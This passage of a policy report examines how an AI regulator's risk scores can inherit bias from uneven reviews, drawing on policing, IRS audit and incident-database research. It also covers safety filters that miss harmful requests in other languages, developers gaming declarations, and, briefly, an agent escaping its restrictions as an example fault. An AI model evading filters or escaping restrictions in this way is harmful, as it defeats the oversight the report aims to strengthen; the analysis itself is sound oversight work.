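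Suppose the search threshold is 20% for white pedestrians and 10% for African Americans. The lower threshold adds searches of African Americans whose probability is between 10% and 20%, which lowers the group's hit rate. An algorithm that learns from search results will then predict less risk for African Americans than it would have if the officers had been even-handed. In the extreme case, officers search every African American they stop, regardless of suspicion, so the algorithm learns the group's true rate, while its estimates for white pedestrians remain too high. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. Group A in the last row of the earlier table gets the same advantage, because reviewers read most of its outputs without any special reason.

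The result depends on several assumptions. The right-hand column of this table is inference about AI reviews, not a finding of the paper.

| Assumption | Would it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| The score learns only from reviewed cases and predicts what reviewers found | Yes, if the regulator trains it that way |
| Reviewers set a lower bar for one group but otherwise judge risk sensibly | Plausible for a developer that attracts suspicion or publicity |
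| Reviewers use relevant information that the score lacks | Very likely, since discretionary reviews exist for this purpose |
| Reviewers detect faults equally well in every group | Doubtful, especially across languages |
| The score can use group membership or work it out from other data | Usually, because declarations name the developer |

If the score's inputs don't reveal which group a case belongs to, reviewer bias may widen or narrow the gap between groups. Other kinds of bias, such as false stereotypes, may have different effects.

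Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They withheld the officer's stated reason for each stop from the algorithms and simulated officers with different degrees of bias by discarding the results of selected searches. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm trained only on search results put fewer African Americans in the half it rated riskier. Algorithms that predicted the officers' decisions, or that assumed unsearched people had no contraband, put more African Americans in that half.

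This finding shows that a regulator cannot infer the direction of a score's bias just from knowing which group it reviewed more. If staff routinely review a famous developer's systems on weak evidence, the low share of reviews that find problems may make those systems look safe. The same habit may make them look dangerous if the regulator counts every unreviewed system as problem-free. The finding compares more biased officers with less biased ones, and it does not mean the resulting score is fair.

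### The tax audits that chased one kind of error

The best-documented case of a target affecting who gets inspected comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS chose 780,627 for ordinary audits. It also used the results of 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS selected returns by stratified random sampling and auditors checked nearly every line.

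Tax returns do not state the filer's race, so the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each filer was Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates using two methods, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. Records for about 2.5 million North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits on the true difference.

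The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The researchers found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

The IRS does not use race to select returns, so the researchers looked for an indirect cause. Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a tax-system benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. In the researchers' main breakdown, this explained about a fifth of the gap, while 70% to 73% came from higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants. Other ways of dividing the gap put that second share between 32% and 83%. According to *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, a summary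 from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits.

Differences in unpaid tax could not fully explain this either. At every level of underreporting, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

### How the target reversed the gap

Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to test whom rules with different objectives would select. Auditors had established the truth about each of these returns, so the researchers could treat them as a small population. Each rule selected 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit, the same share that the IRS audited. Some rules used the actual errors on each return, while others used a model's predictions.

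| How the rule selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

*Overclaimed credits* are benefits that the taxpayer was not entitled to. *Total underreporting* also includes tax that the taxpayer avoided by hiding income or inflating deductions. Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underreporting reverses the gap, even though the returns are the same.

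The reason is that some kinds of mistakes are more common in some groups than in others. Most large credit errors involve children whom the taxpayer was not eligible to claim. Random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. The researchers did not study the cause but suggest that the rules fit some families badly. For example, a person generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even when helping to support that child.

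The returns with the most total underreporting came mostly from people with business income, who had hidden so much of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. This group was disproportionately non-Black. A rule based only on overclaimed credits ranks these returns too low, because a credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not. If the true amounts were known for every return, those chosen for total underreporting would owe an average of $22,578 more than reported, compared with $9,595 for those chosen for overclaimed credits.

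The IRS keeps its selection formulas secret, so the evidence about its actual objective is indirect. But government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated rule with that aim produced a gap close to the real one. The researchers conclude that the objective is an important contributor to the gap.

Prediction errors also appear to widen the racial gap in IRS audit rates. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points. With predictions it was 1.75, and the actual gap was 1.96. There are signs that the errors fall unevenly by race. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

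Changing the target would also cost money. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The more expensive audits would rise from 3% to 93% of the total, so the same number of EITC audits would cost nearly ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the additional tax detected would greatly exceed the additional cost, but in the short term the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits.

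More random audits would not have corrected this problem, because even a rule with perfect information about overclaimed credits selected Black claimants almost twice as often. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it trained its score on faults that are quick to prove. For example, it might be able to confirm a missing privacy notice in an hour but need weeks to confirm that an agent can escape its restrictions. A score that predicts confirmed violations of any kind would then mostly find missing notices, and might send reviewers to small companies without legal staff. This is an inference from the tax case. The earlier formula partly guards against the mistake because it weights each fault by its severity.

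### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows why giving a model every available fact and relying on it to ignore the useless ones can fail when the model predicts a substitute for the real outcome.

Their main example is a model that predicts arrests instead of crimes, because nobody can observe all crimes. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavy policing makes a future arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

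The researchers prove a more general rule for models in which the extra fact has a linear effect. If, among cases alike in the other facts, the extra fact goes with a higher value of the recorded outcome but a lower value of the true one, or the reverse, the model will predict the true outcome at least as well without that fact. The rule does not apply if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random errors, since extra information then generally helps.

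Nobody can check the condition directly without knowing the true outcome. The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, but they had to simulate the actual offending. Whether the model should include location depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects crime.

Press coverage could bias risk scores for AI developers in the way that policing can bias crime predictions. Suppose two developers each have ten recorded incidents, but journalists report half of the first developer's incidents and only a tenth of the second's. The first then had about 20 incidents and the second about 100. A score trained to predict recorded incidents may still rate the first developer as riskier, because its future incidents are more likely to be recorded. Coverage might be a useful predictor, though, if journalists follow developers whose systems cause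 more harm.

### Which AI incidents enter the records

Most of the evidence about AI comes from research on incident databases and automated safety filters, so applying it to expert reviews requires some inference. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

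Small differences at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose an incident must pass six steps to enter the database. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each step, about 26% of such incidents will enter. If another kind has a 60% chance, fewer than 5% will. The first kind would then seem more than five times as common, even if both happened equally often.

The type of harm probably has a large effect on whether it reaches an incident database. The framework predicts that databases will include sudden, dramatic harms that clearly involve AI, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, but miss slow or scattered ones, such as a credit model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly warns that databases may miss emotional dependence on a chatbot, because it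 rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. None of the study's cases includes a child's own account, because every one reached the databases through a journalist, court, regulator or company.

The number of entries can also be a poor guide to the number of people harmed. In a case study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the monitoring framework found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Some entries described one person, while others summarised a general warning or a company's statement about its users.

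Companies' own disclosures have a different gap, as they rarely mention harms to society. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies listed in their US securities filings. Language models sorted 9,001 incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, and 1,901 of the incidents had filings from both before and after to compare. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes or public information.

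For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which is another target that differs from harm. A regulator that used these filings to fill in its declared data would miss the same types of risk.

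### Language

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that incident data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. A system used mainly in Greek or Swahili could therefore have a clean record only because few of the people who submit reports would read about its failures.

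Automated detection is also uneven across languages. In preliminary tests for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety filter, harmful requests escaped detection much more often in translation than in English. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another filter, found that several existing filters flag too few harmful texts in languages other than English. The texts they flag are usually harmful, so their hit rate is high even though their capture rate is low. A developer that measured only the hit rate would wrongly conclude that its filter worked well in those languages.

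A learned score can also wrongly flag harmless text. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translated examples that were all harmful, so it treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Newer filters cover many more languages, but their training data still depend heavily on machine translation from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

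The same paper reviews evidence that models themselves produce harmful content more often in languages with little training data. If so, the earlier example understated B's fault rate by setting it equal to A's. Suppose the true rate in B is 2% instead of 1%, and reviewers notice 40% of its faults. They would record 16 faults in 2,000 outputs, or 0.8%, the same recorded rate as in A, even though B's true rate is twice as high.

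Human review may have a similar weakness, though the evidence is indirect. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts. A correction needs ratings from people with different political views, and a small language community may have too few raters. An AI regulator with one Greek-speaking reviewer might likewise find fewer faults in Greek outputs, but none of these papers measures how well expert safety reviewers perform in different languages.

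### Developers and open models

A developer that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that misuse reports from OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each company invests in detection. The reports also include cases where the company prevented harm, for example by banning an account. A score that counted every reported case as evidence of danger would penalise companies for effective monitoring.

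The effect of a developer's size is less clear. Large companies attract more press coverage, and the state laws on incident reporting in California and New York apply only to a handful of frontier developers. Small developers may therefore have fewer recorded incidents for the same number of faults. This is an inference, because none of these sources compares recorded incidents with a true count by company size. Voluntary reporting adds few of the missing records, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies providing or deploying the systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

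For models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, the argument is entirely inference. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that developers and deployers can collect full data about incidents on their own systems, while outsiders cannot. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, its developer has no logs of that use, so misuse may leave fewer traces than on a company's own service. But outside researchers can test an open model as much as they like, which may reveal more of its flaws. Open models could therefore look too safe in misuse records and too dangerous in lists of published flaws.

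These gaps can affect the regulator's score even if it never trains a model. In the earlier scoring example, finding no matching incident multiplied the odds of a fault by 0.67 when records were good and by 0.97 when they were thin. Suppose the good records cover systems used in English and the thin ones cover systems used in other languages. If the regulator applies 0.67 to both, it lowers its estimated probability of a fault in a non-English system with no match from 4% to 2.7%, when the evidence supports lowering it only to 3.9%.

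## Correcting the bias and keeping it from growing

A risk score trained on uneven reviews helps decide what gets reviewed next. The results of those reviews then train the next version of the score, so a bias that began with people can persist or grow even if no one adds to it.

### The two groups over several rounds

In the earlier example, groups A and B had the same fault rate, but reviewers read 10,000 outputs from A and 2,000 from B, so they recorded 80 faults in A and 16 in B. Suppose the same numbers of new outputs arrive every month, and the developer divides the next 12,000 reviews in proportion to the faults recorded in the last round. That ratio is 5 to 1, so A again gets 10,000 reviews and B gets 2,000. Reviewers again record about 80 faults in A and 16 in B.

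Any other starting split would have reproduced itself in the same way, so this doesn't confirm that the split is right, though the developer may think it does. Chance can also move the split, and nothing then tends to return it to its earlier value. If reviewers happen to record 12 faults in B one month instead of 16, B gets about 1,565 reviews the next month and, on average, the same number in later months.

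If reviewers notice only 40% of the faults in B, compared with 80% in A, the error grows:

| Round | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Faults recorded in A | Faults recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 8 |
| 2 | 10,909 | 1,091 | 87 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 11,429 | 571 | 91 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 11,707 | 293 | 94 | 1.2 |

The ratio of recorded faults in A to those in B doubles each round, from 10 to 1 in the first to 80 to 1 in the fourth, but the fault rate among reviewed outputs stays at 0.8% in A and 0.4% in B. Allocating reviews by fault rate instead of fault count would stop the ratio from growing, though A would still look twice as risky as B.

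Giving all 12,000 reviews to A, the group with the higher score, is worse. Reviewers then record about 96 faults in A and none in B, because they read nothing from B. If the developer counts unreviewed outputs as clean, B's estimated fault rate falls to zero. If the developer trains only on reviewed outputs, B's last estimate stays the same even if B becomes far more dangerous.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

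*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for software that uses crime records to decide where to send police officers. The model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The balls represent the crime records, so every discovery makes another visit to the same neighbourhood more likely.

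If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value, and only the starting balls affect how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. With 80 and 16, like the faults in A and B, the first neighbourhood usually ends up with between 75% and 90% of patrols. However long the police patrol, they may never learn that the crime rates are the same.

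If the crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with the higher rate, but this can take a very long time. The model's equations imply that, from an even split, that neighbourhood's records would have to grow to about 30 billion times their initial number before it got 90% of the patrols. The shift is faster when the rates are further apart. In a simulation based on Oakland drug crime, with rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and records that gradually expired, the model converged on sending every patrol to the busier area within 1,000 days. For groups with similar fault rates, the lasting influence of the first records is probably a more practical danger than a complete shift to one group.

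Crimes that residents report can reduce the effect, because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports reflect the true rates and get half the weight, about 60% of patrols go to the higher-crime Oakland area under the paper's formula, compared with the 57% that would match its share of crime. User complaints could do the same for an AI developer, but only if B's users complain as readily as A's, and the incident records in the previous section give little reason to expect that.

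Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the first round of the example, A gets five-sixths of the reviews. Discarding five-sixths of its 80 faults and one-sixth of B's 16 leaves about 13 in each group, so the next reviews are split equally. The inverse-probability weighting described earlier has the same effect without discarding records. In simulations, the corrected urn converged on the true rates. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, though its predictions still fluctuated around the right ratio.

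The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If reviewers notice only 40% of the faults in B, the correction leaves about 13 faults in A and 7 in B. The error stops growing, but A still looks about twice as risky. The correction also fails once B gets no reviews, because there is nothing to reweight.

### When neglected people stop reporting

A regulator's choices may also affect who sends it information. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an agency that receives more reports about AI risks than it can handle. In an average month, the agency gets 25 reports from the general public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing efforts such as public testing events, and 5 from experts. It observes for three months, then sets its capacity at half the average incoming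 work.

Every report has a handling cost, a potential damage, and an accessibility between 0 and 1, which represents how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The agency calculates:

priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times, over 15 simulated months. The last column is a calculation from their averages:

| Policy | Mean potential damage of handled reports | Mean cost | Damage per unit of cost |
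|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority balanced with diversity of risk types | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Balancing priority with diversity lowers the damage per report by 18%, but the damage per unit of work by only about 5%, because the reports it selects take less work. So in this simulation, covering more types of risk sacrifices very little. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, though. Neither random order nor order of arrival takes damage into account, so the gap between them is probably chance, and a few extreme reports can shift any of these averages.

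The figures also depend heavily on assumptions. The simulation draws damage from a distribution with a scale of 100 for public reports, 200 for crowdsourced ones and 500 for expert ones. The priority policy favours expert reports partly because the researchers made those reports the most damaging. The paper's supplement gives different scales, 150 for crowdsourced reports and 250 for expert ones, so it is unclear how much more damaging expert reports are assumed to be. The model also excludes expert reports about privacy, misinformation or bias.

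The finding about falling participation comes from a further equation. Each month, a source's incentive to report changes as follows, within limits of 0.5 and 1.5:

change = speed of adjustment × (share of its reports handled − share expected) × current incentive

When the agency concentrates on expert reports, the public and crowdsourcing participants have less incentive to report, while experts have more. Security and alignment problems become rarer because the agency handles them, but the content moderation and user experience problems it neglects return. This outcome is plausible, since people may well stop writing to an agency that ignores them, but it follows automatically from the equation. The researchers had no data on people who had stopped reporting.

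They also tested the approach on 152,296 toxic conversations from a collection of about a million that users had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. This test compared the priority policy only with order of arrival. A program called Detoxify rated each conversation for several kinds of toxicity. The potential damage was the highest rating multiplied by 500, and the cost was the sum of the ratings multiplied by 5. The priority policy dealt with the most damaging conversations first, which was almost guaranteed because it sorts partly by damage.

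No conversation in this test could have damage above 500, which is below the simulation's average of 559 under the priority policy. The test therefore contains none of the rare, extreme harms that dominate the simulation. It also has no reporters who could become discouraged. In a smaller test on 10,165 messages from another chatbot, the average priority of handled cases rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Both tests show that sorting brings high-scoring cases forward, but neither provides evidence about actual harm, review costs or falling participation.

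A regulator could itself check for the last of these by counting the reports it receives from each kind of source every quarter. It could also tell people what happened to their reports, even when it did not investigate them.

### Comparing six remedies

No single remedy repairs every gap in the training data:

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reviews | Missing results for low-scoring cases | Reviewers are equally accurate everywhere | Finds fewer faults now |
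| Extra reviews where the score is uncertain | Vague predictions | Doubtful cases get middling scores | Leaves confident mistakes hidden |
| Minimum coverage by category | Groups that drop out of the records | Someone has chosen the right categories | Spends reviews on groups that may be safer |
| Reweighting | Groups with too many or too few reviews | Every case had some chance of review, and the data explain the choice | Makes estimates unstable |
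| Expert agreement used as a label | Missing results for cases that experts never choose | Experts who agree are right | Turns shared blind spots into data |
| A model of the missing labels | Unreviewed cases counted as clean | The model describes reviewers' choices correctly | Is hard to verify |

When past decisions determined which cases have known outcomes, every case needs some chance of selection, as Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Don't Throw It Away!* A fixed cut-off can still work well if the score was learned from representative data. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study the problem in insurance in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, an insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted risk could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigated. An insurer that drew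 claims at random, in proportion to their predicted risk, appeared to learn it. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, the conditions under which random selection works.

The regulator would find fewer faults if it used proportional draws for all 50 reviews. The scores of its 1,000 systems add up to about 40 expected faults, so each system's chance of review would be 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, times its score. A system scored at 60% would have a 75% chance, and one scored at 2% would have a 2.5% chance. With the average scores used earlier, the regulator would review only about 17 of the top 42 systems and find roughly eight faults, instead of 13 or 14. It makes more sense to choose most cases by rank and the rest by chance.

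Revelas and colleagues also prove that an insurer can update its model in the usual way, without correcting for selection, if it selects claims using only recorded data. A regulator does not meet this condition if its staff choose what to review based on a private conversation. Staff can come closer to meeting it by recording what prompted each discretionary review in a form that can be included in the next score.

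**Uncertain scores.** *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes setting aside part of an investigation budget for learning. Investigating transactions at random may waste effort on ones the model already classifies confidently, so one alternative is to investigate those with a predicted fraud probability near 50%. This would add little for the regulator, which already reviews every system that scores above 30%, and it would still miss a dangerous system that scores 2%. A more useful sign of uncertainty would be that a system is unlike anything staff have reviewed before.

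**Minimum coverage.** The developer in the two-group example could guarantee B at least 2,000 of the 12,000 reviews. If the two groups are equally risky, moving 2,000 reviews from A to B doesn't reduce the number of faults that reviewers record. If B's true fault rate is half of A's, reviewers record 8 faults in those 2,000 reviews instead of 16. The developer should choose the 2,000 outputs at random from all of B, not just from suspicious accounts.

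When the chance of review is small, reweighting can let a few cases with very large weights dominate the result. Rateike and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may treat the same person very differently depending on when training stops or which random numbers it starts from. Their method reduces this instability by also learning from cases with unknown outcomes. But it assumes that the true outcome is equally common in every group, and a developer reviewing AI outputs in different languages needs to find out whether that is true.

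**Expert agreement.** For the child-maltreatment hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues first predict which calls workers will investigate, then add any call with less than a 5% chance of investigation to the training data, labelled as harmless. This repaired the model when they had altered the data so that the workers' dismissals were always correct. It didn't change ranking performance on the real data, where workers dismissed few calls so consistently. The method would be dangerous for the regulator, which leaves about 950 systems unreviewed each year mostly because it lacks time, so a system's low chance of review is weak evidence that it is safe.

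Medical datasets often count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) replaces this assumption with estimates. The method trains one model on tested patients to predict illness, and a second model to predict who gets tested. It then estimates each untested patient's probability of illness, retrains the first model on those estimates and the known results, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. During retraining, it lowers an untested patient's estimate more if similar patients usually get tested. This offsets the tendency to underestimate illness in groups that doctors rarely test.

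In simulated data and a partly simulated sepsis task, the method reduced differences in performance between groups without making the ranking worse. But it assumes that, given the other known facts about a patient, group membership affects whether they are tested but not whether they are ill. For groups A and B, this would mean that an output's language affects whether someone reads it but has no separate effect on whether it has a fault. The method also provides no information about cases with no chance of review.

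### Learning from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with selective labels by largely separating learning from enforcement. It trains one of its main audit scores on random audits of about 15,000 returns a year, rather than on its ordinary audits. The drawback is that many random audits examine people who have done nothing wrong.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tests whether one set of audits could both catch underreported tax and estimate its average across the population. The study treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population of taxpayers. Each year, each method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, then estimated the average underreporting for all of them. Audit results arrived a year late, so every method began with two years of random selection.

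| Method | Underreported tax found over nine years | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws that favour high score bands | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

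Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the average error by more than half but reduced the tax found by about 5%. That loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the first three methods overlap.

The third method groups returns into bands by predicted underreporting, picks a band at random with better odds for the higher bands, and then picks a return at random within that band. Each return has a known chance of selection, so the method can weight the results to get an estimate that is right on average. But the estimates have a spread of 31%, so a single one could easily be further off than one from the first method. Giving every band a minimum chance of selection reduces the spread but also reduces the tax found.

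Henderson and colleagues favour this third method because US agencies often need estimates with no systematic bias. An AI regulator without that requirement may do better with the second method, whose estimates were usually closer to the truth in any one run.

Choosing only the highest predictions found a surprising amount of tax, given the danger of feedback. The researchers suggest that prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns caused this method to explore by accident. It also started with 1,200 random audits from a sample the IRS had designed to represent all taxpayers. An AI regulator would have neither advantage, so it should not expect a score trained only on the cases it chose to review to do as well.

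### The price of eight random reviews

In the regulator's first year, discretionary reviews had a hit rate of 23%. At that rate, eight more of them would find 8 × 0.23 = 1.84 faults. Eight random reviews find 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 on average if their hit rate equals the base rate of 4%. By choosing the eight at random, the regulator therefore finds about 1.5 fewer faults a year, or roughly a tenth of what it could otherwise find. In the earlier break-even example, finding a fault prevented an average loss worth 200 staff-days, so finding 1.5 fewer faults leaves about 300 staff-days' worth of loss unprevented.

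This is probably an upper limit, since the earlier estimate, based on the next eight systems in the ranking, was about one fault a year. The loss could also shrink over time if the random reviews reveal a type of fault that the score has been missing.

Eight random reviews a year are too few to train a score on alone, since they would find only one or two faults in five years. They help training mainly by giving every kind of system a chance of being reviewed. The regulator could increase this benefit by drawing four of the eight from categories with few past reviews, such as systems used mainly in languages other than English, and four from the whole list. This would cost about the same but make estimates for the whole list less precise.

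Random review is a better source of training data for a developer with many outputs. If the developer chose 600 of its 12,000 monthly reviews at random, it would record about five faults from them each month, or hundreds over several years.

### Why more of the same data does not help

None of the six remedies corrects for reviewers who miss more faults in one group than in the other. If reviewers who notice 80% of the faults in A and 40% in B read all 200,000 outputs, they would record 800 faults in A and 400 in B, even though each group has 1,000. The developer would then be more confident in the wrong conclusion that A has twice as many faults as B.

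*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers tested five ways of choosing which cases to label next, including random choice, choosing uncertain cases, and methods designed to reduce unfairness. In one experiment, they used census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, as a substitute for what people deserve to earn. To represent the true target, they relabelled some lower-earning women as positive until women and men had the same share of positive cases.

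As one of the five fairness methods collected more labels, the accuracy gap between women and men shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the true target. Judged by the recorded labels, the model seemed less accurate for men, but it was actually less accurate for women. A method that collects extra data from whichever group seems worse off would have collected it from men. The other four methods showed a similar pattern.

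The second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each post, the researchers used the label from the available annotator most biased against African American English. Again, the measured gap shrank while the true gap grew. This choice of labels was a deliberate worst case, and the true target in the first experiment was simulated, so the size of these effects may not carry over to AI reviews. But the experiments show that a shrinking gap in a developer's own records doesn't prove that the true gap is shrinking.

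The developer needs to measure separately what share of faults its reviewers notice. For example, fluent reviewers could reread the 2,000 outputs from B without seeing the first verdicts. Suppose they find 16 of the 20 faults, or 80%. If the original reviewers recorded about six of those 16, that suggests the original reviewers notice about 40% of faults. This estimate will be too high if both sets of reviewers tend to miss the same subtle faults.

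With numbers this small, the result would be imprecise. Mixing 100 known faults into each group's review queue would give a better estimate, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones. The developer could then divide each group's recorded faults by the share of known faults that reviewers noticed in that group. For A, 80 ÷ 0.8 gives 100 faults in 10,000 outputs, and for B, 8 ÷ 0.4 gives 20 in 2,000. The estimated fault rate is 1% for both groups, which is correct.

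## Scoring developers who know they are being scored

A review takes up a developer's time and may delay a product, so a developer has a reason to look safer than it is. It can leave out or misstate data in its declarations, stay just below a threshold, split one product into several, or report fewer incidents. The score then becomes less accurate, and more of the reviews fall on developers who answered honestly. The corrections in the previous section don't account for this, because they assume that developers describe their systems the same way however the regulator uses the answers.

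A developer who learns that its system's risk score is higher because the system makes payments without approval may add an approval step, which makes the system safer. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) distinguishes this kind of honest improvement, which changes the facts, from gaming, which changes only what the score records. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2, with a further loss of 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If the chance is 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

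### When misstatement stops paying

Economists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. A misstatement stops paying when:

probability of review × detection rate × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer saves $100,000 by understating what its system can do and so avoiding a review, but loses $1 million if it is caught. A reviewer who checks the declaration notices the misstatement 80% of the time. Honesty is then the better choice only if reviewers check more than 100,000 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000) = 12.5% of declarations.

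A published cut-off with no review below it fails this test however large the penalty is. A developer whose false answers bring it below the cut-off has no chance of review, so its expected penalty is zero. The eight random reviews help only a little, because they cover just 0.8% of the 958 systems not selected by score or by staff, which makes the expected penalty about $6,700. With so few reviews, the penalty would have to be about $15 million to pass the test.

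Reviewing 12.5% of those systems would take 120 full reviews, more than twice the yearly budget. But the regulator can check a declaration against logs and the running system without looking for every possible fault. If each check takes two staff-days, 120 checks would take 240 staff-days, the same as 12 full reviews.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, show how to reduce that number. In their model, an agency publishes its scoring rule, which uses both facts it already knows and facts people report about themselves. When the agency applies a fixed threshold, the best policy is to check at random, with equal probability, everyone who could have gained by lying. Unequal probabilities would make some lies safer than others. Suppose the regulator already knows enough about 558 of the 958 systems to be sure that no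 answer from their developers could have brought them up to the threshold. It then needs to check only 12.5% of the other 400, which is 50 checks or 100 staff-days.

The thoroughness of each check matters as much as the number of checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that an auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls, with 80% detection, has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, rising to 69% over three yearly audits. If the regulator checked only 8 of 20 fields in each declaration, it would have to check 31% of developers instead of 12.5%. Checking the fields would take the same total time if every field took equally long, but the regulator would also have to arrange access to more developers, so fewer, fuller checks would take less time overall.

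Developers also differ in how much they gain from a misstatement. If a misstatement saves a developer $2 million by avoiding a delayed launch, a $1 million penalty, the most Illinois can charge for a first skipped audit, cannot deter it even if the regulator checks everyone. To deter such developers, the regulator would need larger penalties or the power to suspend a system.

### Why a higher penalty may not be enough

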